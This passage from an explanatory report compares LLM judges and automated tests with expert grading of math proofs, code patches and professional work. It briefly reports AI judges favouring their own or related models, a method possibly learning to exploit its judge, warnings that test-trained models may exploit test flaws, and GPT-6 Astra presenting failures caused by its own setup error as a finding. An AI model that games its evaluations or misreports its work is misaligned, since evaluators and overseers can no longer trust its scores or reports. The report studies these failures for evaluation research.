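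The totals from o4-mini were closer to the human totals, but it ranked itself first and gave solutions from OpenAI models 41.3% more points than the human marks would predict. Claude 3.7 had a smaller bias of 8.1% toward OpenAI models, and o3-mini had a slight bias against them. A style shared by OpenAI models might explain o4-mini's preference, and o4-mini might also have missed the kinds of mistakes that related models make.

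### Single proofs and model totals

The Open Proof Corpus is much larger, with 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 problems. Thirteen former olympiad participants or finalists in national selection marked each proof as correct or incorrect. For part of the work, they saw a list of possible errors compiled by o4-mini, but their agreement with o4-mini didn't change significantly after they started seeing the list. About 10% of the proofs were marked by two people, who agreed on 90.4% of them.

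Dekoninck and colleagues tested LLM judges on 292 of the proofs, 36% of which were correct:

| Judge | Agreement with human marks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, majority of five runs | 90.8% |
| GPT-5, one run | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one run | 85.4% |
| o4-mini, one run | 83.8% |
| Program that fails every proof | 64% |
| GPT-4.1, one run | 61.4% |

If two graders make mistakes independently, 90.4% agreement means each is wrong about 5% of the time. By the same reasoning, a single run of GPT-5 is wrong about 6% of the time. The comparison is slightly inexact because the human figure comes from a different sample of the same corpus.

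These results look much better than those from the USAMO, even for o4-mini, which was used in both tests. Dekoninck and colleagues note that deciding whether a proof is correct is easier than giving it points, and that they put a lot of work into the prompts. Self-judging remained a weakness, with o3 correctly judging 77% of its own proofs and at least 85% of those by three other models. This fits the general link between solving a problem and judging answers to it.

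IMO-Bench, a set of benchmarks by Luong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, contains two tests of proof judging with very different results. In one, experts marked 840 solutions by 14 models to 60 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the same solutions using a reference solution and guidelines. The models' average scores from the experts and from Gemini had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 on the 30 easier problems and 0.93 on the 30 harder ones.

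The other test uses 1,000 solutions that experts marked from 0 to 7. A judge sees only the problem and the solution, and sorts the solution into one of four categories, from correct to incorrect. The best judge, o3, chose the right category for 54.0% of the solutions and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 44.3%, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

The difference comes partly from the missing reference and guidelines and partly from averaging. Suppose a judge's errors on single proofs have a standard deviation of two points out of seven and don't favour any model. Over 30 problems, the error in a model's average is about 2/√30 = 0.37 points, or 5% of the maximum. Human scores on the easier problems ranged from 12% to 89%, so an error of that size hardly affects the correlation, but it could easily reverse the order of o3 (54.8%) and GPT-5 (59.0%). On the harder problems, one Gemini model was far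 ahead at 65.7%, and a single outlier like that can raise the correlation. Across 170 internal Google systems, the correlation was 0.87.

Luong and colleagues also found that their judge sometimes missed high-level logical errors and scored correct but unusual solutions too low. They used human marks for all their main results.

### What a marking scheme adds

A correct reference removed most of the judges' errors on finance questions, but it made little difference in the Open Proof Corpus. With a correct solution, GPT-5's judging accuracy went from 89.3% to 89.0% and o3's from 83.1% to 85.9%. Neither change was significant. A judge can check a numerical answer against the correct number, but can't find the error in a proof just by comparing it with a correct proof that takes a different approach.

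Marking schemes help more when a judge has to give partial credit. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had five experts mark 435 proofs from 0 to 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a scheme for each problem, listing the points for each step and the deductions for common gaps. Judges then used different materials to mark the proofs. The table gives the average size of their errors in points, and their bias, which is positive when a judge is too generous.

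| Material given to the judge | o3: error | o3: bias | DeepSeek-R1: error | DeepSeek-R1: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | +0.92 | 2.84 | +2.58 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 | 2.74 | +2.45 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 | 1.30 | +0.42 |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 | 1.36 | +0.73 |

Without either document, o3 overscored weak proofs, those the experts had marked 0 to 2, by an average of 1.7 points. It probably detected that these proofs were incomplete but overestimated how much of the problem they solved.

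Part of the improvement comes from using the same marking scheme as the experts. When Ma and colleagues replaced that scheme with a newly generated one, o3 agreed less with the experts, even though the experts had not followed the original strictly. A different scheme may be just as fair and still lead to different marks.

### Proof grading in 2026

An LLM judge can pass about the same share of proofs as human experts and still get many individual verdicts wrong. For *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts marked more than 1,300 proofs of 272 university mathematics problems and accepted 67.7% of the proofs. DeepSeek-V3 accepted a similar share, 72.2%, but it accepted 39.6% of the proofs the experts had rejected and rejected 12.3% of those they had accepted. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest of the seven judges, still accepted 38.0% of the proofs the experts had rejected,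 and Llama 4 Maverick accepted 74.8%.

The bias also depended on the field. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores Llama 4 Maverick gave in combinatorics were 0.36 too high, while those DeepSeek-V3 gave in complex analysis were 0.14 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept complex analysis proofs that skip routine steps, while the judges mark them down. Because the bias varies by field, the same judges would grade a benchmark more generously if it contained more combinatorics.

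Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* that judges sometimes repeat a flawed step in their own reasoning and approve it, and sometimes fill a gap in the proof with their own argument and then mark the proof correct. One of their prompts makes use of this gap-filling by telling the judge to repair the proof and to fail it if the repair was more than trivial. But a stricter prompt that demanded step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points, mainly because the judge rejected correct proofs.

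The newest contest results are more encouraging for judges. The models have also improved enormously, and GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, had three LLMs mark the solutions, discuss larger disagreements and keep the lowest of their three marks, because LLM judges tend to be generous. The researchers then reviewed every solution. These are the scores for the three models that also served as judges:

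| Candidate model | After human review | GPT-5.4 alone | Claude Opus 4.6 alone | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | Three judges together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% | 73.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% | 46.4% |

GPT-5.4 alone nearly reproduced the final scores, while the other two judges overrated the weaker candidates. However, the human marks were not independent, because the reviewers had read the judges' explanations and, on the two geometry problems, assumed that the judges had found every error. Many of the remaining disagreements came from minor wording problems in the marking schemes.

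A test with planted errors gave worse results. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made 48 flawed solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems, mostly by inserting subtle errors into correct proofs. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences in marks more than small ones. Two experts reached 0.76. No LLM judge reached 0.70 even with the reference solution and marking scheme, or exceeded 0.53 without them. Planted errors are probably harder to notice than those in a model's own failed attempt, because the rest of the proof is sound and well written. The small sample makes the exact figures uncertain.

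Judge scores also become less trustworthy when developers use them to improve a system. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), which describes a method for solving competition problems, treats a gap between the judge's scores and experts' scores as a possible sign that the method has learned to exploit the judge.

Benchmark builders can avoid checking the mathematics by asking models to prove false statements. In BrokenArXiv, a benchmark from *Beyond Benchmarks*, models must try to prove claims that recent papers have refuted. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the judge only has to decide whether the model claimed one, changed the statement or admitted failure. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 95 of 100 responses, and three of the five disagreements were the annotator's mistakes. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can prove true statements.

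### Lean as a key for the whole argument

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. The user writes a statement and a proof in formal code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. The check fails if even one step is missing. The kernel accepts any valid proof of the statement, however unusual, so nobody needs to supply a reference solution or a marking scheme.

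Formal proofs are harder to write than proofs in ordinary language. In the Open Proof Corpus, people accepted Gemini 2.5 Pro's ordinary-language proofs for almost 83% of a set of university competition problems, while the best comparable formal model solved less than 19% of the benchmark those problems came from. By September 2026, models could formally prove many results from new research papers. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 proved 47.2% of 53 such results and GPT-6.1 Sol proved 35.8%. A person had selected results whose proofs were feasible in Lean.

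Somebody still has to decide whether the formal statement means the same as the original. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the calculus theorem that every continuous function f on a non-empty compact set K, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, has a maximum. This means there is a point x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.

If the formal version omits "non-empty", it is false, because an empty set contains no point x, and even a model that can prove the actual theorem would fail. If the version swaps the order of the quantifiers and requires that for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x), the proof is trivial, since x can be y, and a model could pass without proving anything about maxima. Lean accepts all three versions as well-formed statements.

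*Beyond Compilation* (2026), which collected 227 statements from university textbooks, notes that one statement may have several faithful translations into Lean, so simply comparing a translation with a reference can't settle whether it is faithful. For the research benchmark in *Beyond Benchmarks*, one of the researchers with Lean experience compared each formal statement with the claim in the source paper. A separate program prevented models from changing the statement's meaning in their proofs. This takes people much less work than marking proofs, because they check each statement only once, however many models attempt it.

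Using Lean to mark a proof in ordinary language is riskier, because the argument has to be translated as well. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs step by step. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and Lean rejected the translated statement. The system then revised the statement until Lean accepted it, which removed the student's mistake.

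## Software and professional work: automatic tests against expert review

Most programming benchmarks run the model's code against a set of tests, a weaker check than Lean's, which covers every step of a formal proof. Code can pass its tests and still be unfit to use, just as a wrong argument in mathematics can lead to the right answer. When maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed AI-written code that had passed its tests, they would have accepted only about 40% of it. Most office work has no such tests, so experts have to compare the finished documents. These experts often disagree with each other, and OpenAI's automatic grader agrees with them almost as often as they agree among themselves.

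### Fifteen attempts, none ready to use

Programmers contribute to an open-source project by sending a pull request, which is a proposed change to its code. The project's maintainers review the change and either merge it or ask for improvements. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, compared this kind of review with automatic tests. It used 18 real tasks from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers an average of 1.3 hours each.

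An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could edit files and run commands, but it couldn't see the tests, which came from the programmers' own solutions. It passed all the tests for a task in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found none that a maintainer could merge as it was. The table shows how common each fault was:

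| Fault | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests were fairly good at detecting whether the core function worked. The other faults were about as common in the code that passed as in the code that failed, though four attempts are too few for a firm conclusion. METR's staff estimated that the passing attempts needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time a programmer had taken to do the whole task.

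One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting characters such as emoji, which a computer may store as several units. The project had 26 test cases for it. The agent's function counts the characters by adding one to the number of breaks between them, then checks whether the count is zero, which it can never be. A careful reviewer would ask for this useless check to be removed, but the tests can't detect it because it never changes what the function returns.

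The reviewers weren't maintainers of these projects, and they knew that an agent had written the code. Both projects also have stricter standards than most software needs, since a script that someone runs once and deletes, for example, doesn't need documentation.

### Maintainers review code that passed SWE-bench

METR answered some of these objections in its second study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The study drew on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. A model gets a problem's description and the project's code, and its solution, called a patch, passes if it satisfies the tests from the original human fix. Four active maintainers of three of these projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 of the problems. They didn't know whether a person or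 a model had written a patch, although they could sometimes have guessed.

Maintainers sometimes reject good code too, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. On average, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to a merge, so most of the rejected ones were close to acceptable.

To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose code the maintainers accepted on 34% of the problems gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the models' test scores were 35 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates before this adjustment and 24 points higher after it. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the problems and that the maintainers would have merged its code on about 23%. They therefore accepted about 40% of the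 AI patches that passed, compared with 68% of the human ones.

The 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points because it is based on 47 patches. The adjusted gap would be 16 points if the true rate were 55%, and 30 points if it were 81%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty, but the gap remains substantial either way.

Dividing by 68% also assumes that the maintainers never accept code they should reject. If they wrongly accepted one in ten unfit patches, about 50% of the passing AI patches should have been merged, not the 58% METR estimated. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human patches, which would make the adjusted gap too large. METR removed leftover debugging files from the AI patches and told the maintainers not to reject a patch for lacking its own tests, which favoured the models.

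The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting code that had passed the tests. Some patches didn't solve the problem or contained bugs, some broke other parts of the project, and some were too long or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't work properly. With Claude Opus 4, many outright failures became patches whose only fault was poor code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

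That weakness affects the ranking. METR also estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time:

| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
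| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last by the maintainers' decisions. The exact times are unreliable because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, so METR had to extrapolate. The times also do not seem to be adjusted for the human code that the maintainers rejected, which makes a 50% success rate a harsh requirement. The overall drop is much better supported than the order of the models in the last column.

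The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the variation may come from that person's standards rather than the project. METR found some signs that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but this difference largely disappeared when it counted only models that were the best available when released.

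These results don't rule out that the models could have written acceptable code. Each had one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems with style and conventions. The newest model in the study was from 2025, so today's models may do better.

### Tests that reject good code

Tests can also be too strict. A programmer writes them to confirm one particular fix, so another correct fix may fail because it behaves slightly differently. For example, a problem description might require only that a program reject negative ages, while the test also checks for specific wording in the error message. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes this as a general risk of taking tests from pull requests, and adds that problem descriptions often don't match their tests because the people involved settled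 the details in discussion.

METR assumed that the maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on 31 failed patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected an acceptable solution. The patches weren't a random sample, but if such errors are this rare overall, they can't explain much of the gap.

Bad tests, like wrong answer keys, matter more as models improve. According to *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026), OpenAI argued in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified no longer measures progress among the best models. OpenAI's two reasons were faulty tests and contamination, meaning that models may have seen the problems or their solutions in training.

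### GDPval: experts compare finished work

Few office tasks come with automatic tests. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing legal documents, sales forecasts and engineering drawings. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied their own finished versions. A task takes an expert about seven hours. The main results come from a public subset of 220 tasks.

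In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare a model's work with that of another expert in the same occupation. The graders saw the request, any accompanying files and the unlabelled results, then ranked the results and gave written reasons. The blinding was imperfect because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

This kind of grading takes a lot of expert time. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. An expert's first comparison on a task took 109 minutes on average. At that rate, grading one model would take up to 3,600 hours, though later comparisons on the same task probably went faster.

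OpenAI therefore also trained an automatic grader based on GPT-5. To compare it with the experts, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a number: 1 if the model's work was better, 0 if the human's was better, and 0.5 for a tie. If H is an expert's verdict and A is the grader's, their agreement is the average of

1 − |H − A|

Opposite choices count as 0, and a tie against a win counts as 0.5. By this measure, agreement was 65.7% between the grader and experts, and 70.8% between experts.

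Both figures are low for this measure, so the five-point difference is weak evidence that the grader is almost as good as an expert. On average, experts preferred the work of the four OpenAI models in the paper's cost analysis to the human version only 29% of the time. A program that always chose the human version would therefore agree with experts on those models about 71% of the time, or slightly less if the 29% leaves out ties. The comparison is rough because the grader's average also covers other companies' models, but the program would agree with experts about as often as they agree with each other, even though it would give every model a win rate of zero.

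Patwardhan and colleagues didn't use Cohen's kappa because their verdicts have an order, with a tie in the middle. Weighted kappa can handle ordered verdicts and would have shown how much of the agreement was due to chance.

The grader also agreed with experts less when it assessed capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence of self-preference, since the grader is an OpenAI model. Lower agreement alone doesn't show that the grader was too generous to these models, but an outside result from Inspect Evals points in that direction. In a run it reports, the automatic grader gave a higher score than the 31.9% win rate on OpenAI's official leaderboard. However, a separate run of a model can produce better or worse work, so the grader may not be the only cause.

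OpenAI says that the automatic grader is not "a full substitute for industry expert graders" and recommends comparison by human experts. It marks 12 of the 220 public tasks as unsuitable for the grader, which has no internet access, can run only Python code and handles sounds other than speech poorly. The grader may also display a document in different fonts from the ones its author used, which matters when layout is part of the job.

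A win rate doesn't show how often a model's work was usable, because usable work can still lose to a better human version. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate the work on which GPT-5 had lost. The experts most often rated it acceptable but weaker than the human's. In about 29% of ratings they judged it unfit for use, including about 3% in which they called it catastrophic, for example because it contained a wrong diagnosis. In another 23% they judged GPT-5's version better than the human's. A GDPval win depends on how good the human competitor was, unlike a maintainer's decision to merge, which applies a fixed standard.

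Some of the faults experts disliked were also easy to fix. GPT-5 often lost because of formatting errors, such as black squares in PDF files. Telling it to check its files before submitting them, along with some technical changes, raised its win rate by about five percentage points.

### Epoch AI grades models on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, reports in *How close is AI to taking my job?* that GPT-5.2 reached parity with GDPval's experts, yet AI's effects on the economy remained small. The group then tested models on work its own staff do.

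Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 round, in which six models each attempted 11 tasks. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and experiment planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, received roughly the information a new employee would get, and had one attempt without help.

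In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) score each piece of work by the percentage of items it satisfies on a rubric based on what Epoch expects of its employees. They report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%, but stress that this doesn't mean a model could do 65% of the job. Every one of those pieces of work would have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it, and the items a model missed may have been the hardest.

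In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. An automatic check could have confirmed that the experiment ran and that the report contained a result, but it took someone who understood the experiment to recognize that the result came from a mistake in the setup.

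Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data center. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record with a score of 174 on Epoch's index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on the index, but when staff graded the work by hand, Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 65%.

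One explanation is that most benchmarks use tasks that are easy to score automatically, and the two models differ more on work that requires judgment. In Hong's research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Few benchmarks test for such weaknesses.

The gap might also be partly luck. If the November round had about 11 tasks, as the October one did, a single task on which one model scored 80% and the other zero would separate their averages by seven points. If the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference over 11 tasks would have a standard error of 7.5 points, and the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 30 points. The previous versions of the two models had tied a month earlier.

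Epoch's staff grade tasks from their own work, so they know which errors matter and what a good result looks like. But they also judge by their own organization's habits. In one task, Fable 5.1 produced a crowded chart, while an Epoch designer produced a simple one that matched the house style. Another employer might care less about that style, or might want the extra detail. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart task in October because Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The average score therefore covers work that is still difficult for models, not everything that Epoch's staff do.

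Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A model that checked its own draft might therefore have left it unrevised, and an LLM judge used instead of the staff might have missed the shortfall.

### When tests are the better measure

Despite their gaps, tests are often the better choice for comparing models. A program can run them on all 500 SWE-bench problems repeatedly, applying the same standard each time. If a model solves about half the problems, the standard error of its score is about two points on the full set, compared with five on the 95 problems that METR's maintainers reviewed. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the code that their own projects had merged. That noise would hide small improvements between two versions of a model.

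Tests can also find errors that a reader overlooks. A bug that appears only with an empty list or a leap-year date is hard to notice when reading the code, but a test can easily trigger it. METR couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks during the review, so it told the maintainers that the code had already passed a set of tests, and they relied on that. If the only question is whether code gives the right result, a broad set of tests is more dependable than an opinion about how the code looks.

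The advantage shrinks when developers train models to pass tests. METR warns that such training may improve what the tests measure faster than it improves documentation or readability, and may encourage models to exploit flaws in the tests. It suggests that good enough LLM judges could reward documentation and readability. If AI agents end up maintaining most code, some conventions that help human readers may matter less, though METR thinks most will remain useful as projects grow.

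Evaluators can also use tests as a filter and have people review only what passes, as METR did in its main analysis. This spared the maintainers from reviewing roughly two-fifths of the patches. Filtering would save much less time with newer models that pass nearly all the tests, because the maintainers would still have to review almost every patch.

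## Improving a judge and correcting its scores with human labels

METR's maintainers and Epoch's staff could review only a few hundred pieces of work, and most evaluators have less expert time than that. Evaluators can try to improve an LLM judge by changing its prompt, its rating scale or the model behind it. They can also correct the judge's scores using a sample of answers marked by people. Experiments from 2026 suggest that elaborate prompts improve judging little with current models. Statistical corrections help more, but the safest ones need human labels for each candidate model, and they save the fewest labels on the strongest models.

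### Short prompts and elaborate ones

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compares five ways of setting up a judge for the research organization RAND. The simplest puts the whole rubric in one prompt and asks for a score. Two others divide the work, one into a list of items and the other into a tree of smaller criteria. In the fourth, a language model rewrites the rubric first. In the fifth, a program called DSPy searches for the prompt that does best on practice examples.

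They tested these methods with five LLMs on four sets of expert-graded work: argumentative essays, long answers about biology, biology tasks for AI agents, and responses to harmful requests. They measured the average error as a share of the rating scale's range, so a one-point error on a scale from 1 to 5 counts as 25%. The single rubric reduced this error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders, more than any other method. Splitting the rubric into smaller criteria consistently did worse. Automatic rewriting and DSPy often added noise or fitted the synthetic practice examples too closely.

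At least two of the baselines used weaker models (Prometheus, an open model trained for judging, and the small GPT-4.1 Nano), so some of the improvement may come from the stronger model rather than the method. In several cases the single rubric also matched or beat non-expert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost, but that comparison was a small pilot, and non-experts are a low standard for biology.

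Soumik tested bias-reduction strategies on 400 MT-Bench items and got similarly mixed results. Only five combinations of judge and strategy brought a significant improvement. The largest was 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, but no strategy significantly helped GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 60 versions of a judge marked the answers. The versions combined ten models, three prompt lengths and two levels of reasoning effort, and all were given the official answer. Their average accuracy was 96.5%, and the lowest was 92.7%.

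The method partly guarantees this high figure. On 553 of the questions, at least 90% of the versions gave the same verdict, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff took that verdict as the truth. They judged only the other 47 by hand. Even if every version had been wrong on all 47, average accuracy would still have been 90% or more. An overall average of 96.5% means that the average on those 47 questions was between 60% and 82%. Two versions that differed only in the model disagreed on 36.5% of them.

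The length of the prompt hardly changed the number of errors, but it did change the share that were false accepts. That share was 81.3% with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest, which added detailed instructions and examples. At roughly 21 errors per 600 answers, the short prompt would overstate a candidate's score by about two percentage points and the long one by almost nothing. Two evaluators could therefore use equally accurate judges on the same answers and publish scores two points apart.

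The choice of model had an even larger effect on the direction of errors. At least 96.6% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were false accepts under every setting, possibly because it favours answers from another Gemini model. Reasoning effort made no measurable difference, unlike in the earlier tests where judges had no reference.

### The choice of rating scale

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had judges rate about 500 sentences for positivity and about 500 for toxicity. People had rated the same sentences from 1 to 7. The judges used that scale or one of three others, and the researchers converted all scores to the 1–7 range. On average, a judge's mean score was only 0.11 points away from the human mean, but changing the scale alone could move it by up to 0.93 points. This was mainly due to a scale from −3 to 3, on which judges rated toxicity too high. They may have read the zero as "neutral"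 rather than as the middle of the range.

The finer scales, from 0 to 1 with decimals and from 0 to 100, had an average error of 0.44 points on a single sentence, compared with 0.55 for the two seven-point scales.

Li, Zhao and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). Twelve graduate students and six LLMs scored 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The average LLM score agreed best with the average human score on the 0–5 scale and worst on 0–10. All graders could give fractions on every scale, so the result can't be due to some scales allowing finer scores than others. The best scale varied by benchmark, and MT-Bench didn't follow the overall pattern.

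So no single scale is best for every task. The more useful finding may be that a judge's scores on different scales aren't always interchangeable. After conversion to a common range, the LLMs' scores matched well across scales for objective tasks, such as rating how similar two sentences are, but much less well for MT-Bench answers and SummEval summaries. An evaluator who changes the scale halfway through a project therefore can't rely on rescaling the old scores to make them comparable with the new ones.

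### Panels that make the same mistakes

Averaging the scores of several judges is a common way to reduce error. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged three judges built on different models, the deviation from the human ratings fell by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment. This is close to the best one could expect, since averaging three independent errors of similar size would reduce the error by about 42%. The errors partly cancelled because some models tended to rate too high and others too low.

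A panel helps much less when its members err on the same answers. Suppose three judges are each right 90% of the time and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the panel is right 97.2% of the time. Now suppose each judge is still right 90% of the time, but 5% of the answers mislead all three, and the judges' errors on the rest are independent. The panel is then right only 94.2% of the time. Adding more judges that are misled by the same answers cannot raise its accuracy above 95%.

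Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured how often such shared errors occur. They compared Jev, a decision model like those Subramanian tested, with three LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They took the 12 errors Jev was most confident about from each of seven sets of human ratings, 84 in total. The LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), even though Jev writes no text. If the errors were independent, the rate would have been about 50%, estimated from how often each LLM gave the same wrong answer to comparable items.

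A jury that takes the median of the three LLM verdicts would have corrected very few of these errors. The median differs from Jev's answer only if at least two of the three judges do. Only ten verdicts differed, so the jury must have repeated at least 79 of the 84 wrong answers. Across all the data, no median jury was significantly more accurate than the best single judge. Using larger models from the same three companies didn't solve the problem either, since they repeated 94.8% of the confident errors.

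Some of these errors may not be real errors. Jev made 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, and in 62 of them the raters had disagreed about the item. The judges and raters also read different instructions, so the judges may not have known some of the raters' conventions. Either way, an evaluator can't treat agreement among the four judges as confirmation, because on all seven sets the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels.

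Rao and Callison-Burch also tested cascades, in which the cheap model marks every answer and passes its uncertain cases to an LLM judge. On most sets, a cascade could match the best LLM judge for less than half its cost. But no cascade with Jev and the cheaper LLM judges beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, because when Jev marked an answer incorrectly, the LLMs usually did too.

### Repeatable scores and accurate ones

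Getting nearly the same scores from a judge on repeated runs, as evaluators often report, shows little about its accuracy. A judge that gave every answer 80 points would be perfectly repeatable. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%. But their average scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine human raters, and LLaMA scored 23 points too high on average.

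The human raters agreed closely with one another, so noise in their ratings can't explain the gap. Qwen was less repeatable than LLaMA but more accurate, so repeatability would have been a poor basis for choosing between them. Both judges are small, old models, and the answers came from a version of GPT-2, released in 2019, so the figures don't describe current judges.

KR-20, a reliability measure from educational testing, can be just as misleading when applied to a judge. It is high when answers that meet one item on a checklist tend to meet the other items too. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) built 210 short science answers from known parts, so that the correct mark for every checklist item was certain. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, Claude Haiku 4.5's marks had a KR-20 of 0.522, and the correct marks had a KR-20 of 0.523. If KR-20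 were read as the grader's reliability, a perfect grader would therefore look mediocre too.

The coefficient depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. In Zhu's simulations, a judge with a constant 4.7% error rate had a KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on that difference in quality.

Comparing the judge's marks with the correct ones showed that it accepted 10.4% of the checklist items that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. Rewriting those five would probably improve the judge more than any general change to its prompt, but finding them required the correct marks.

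### Solving for the true pass rate

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves that, in pairwise comparisons, a judge's verdicts alone can't show whether longer answers win because they are better or because the judge is biased toward length. Any correction based only on verdicts, such as AlpacaEval's length correction, therefore depends on an assumption. The paper suggests either checking the assumption with a few trusted labels or showing the judge the same content in different presentations. Among 15 judges, it found a strong preference for length in cheap models and none in the leading ones, so a correction that improves one judge's scores may make another's less accurate.

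With human labels, evaluators can estimate the judge's error rates and work out what the score would have been without them. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges. It uses four quantities:

- The true rate is the share of the candidate's answers that are right according to people.
- The judged rate is the share that the judge passes.
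- Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge passes.
- Specificity is the share of wrong answers that the judge fails, which is one minus the false-accept rate.

In these terms, the first section's formula for the measured pass rate is

judged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

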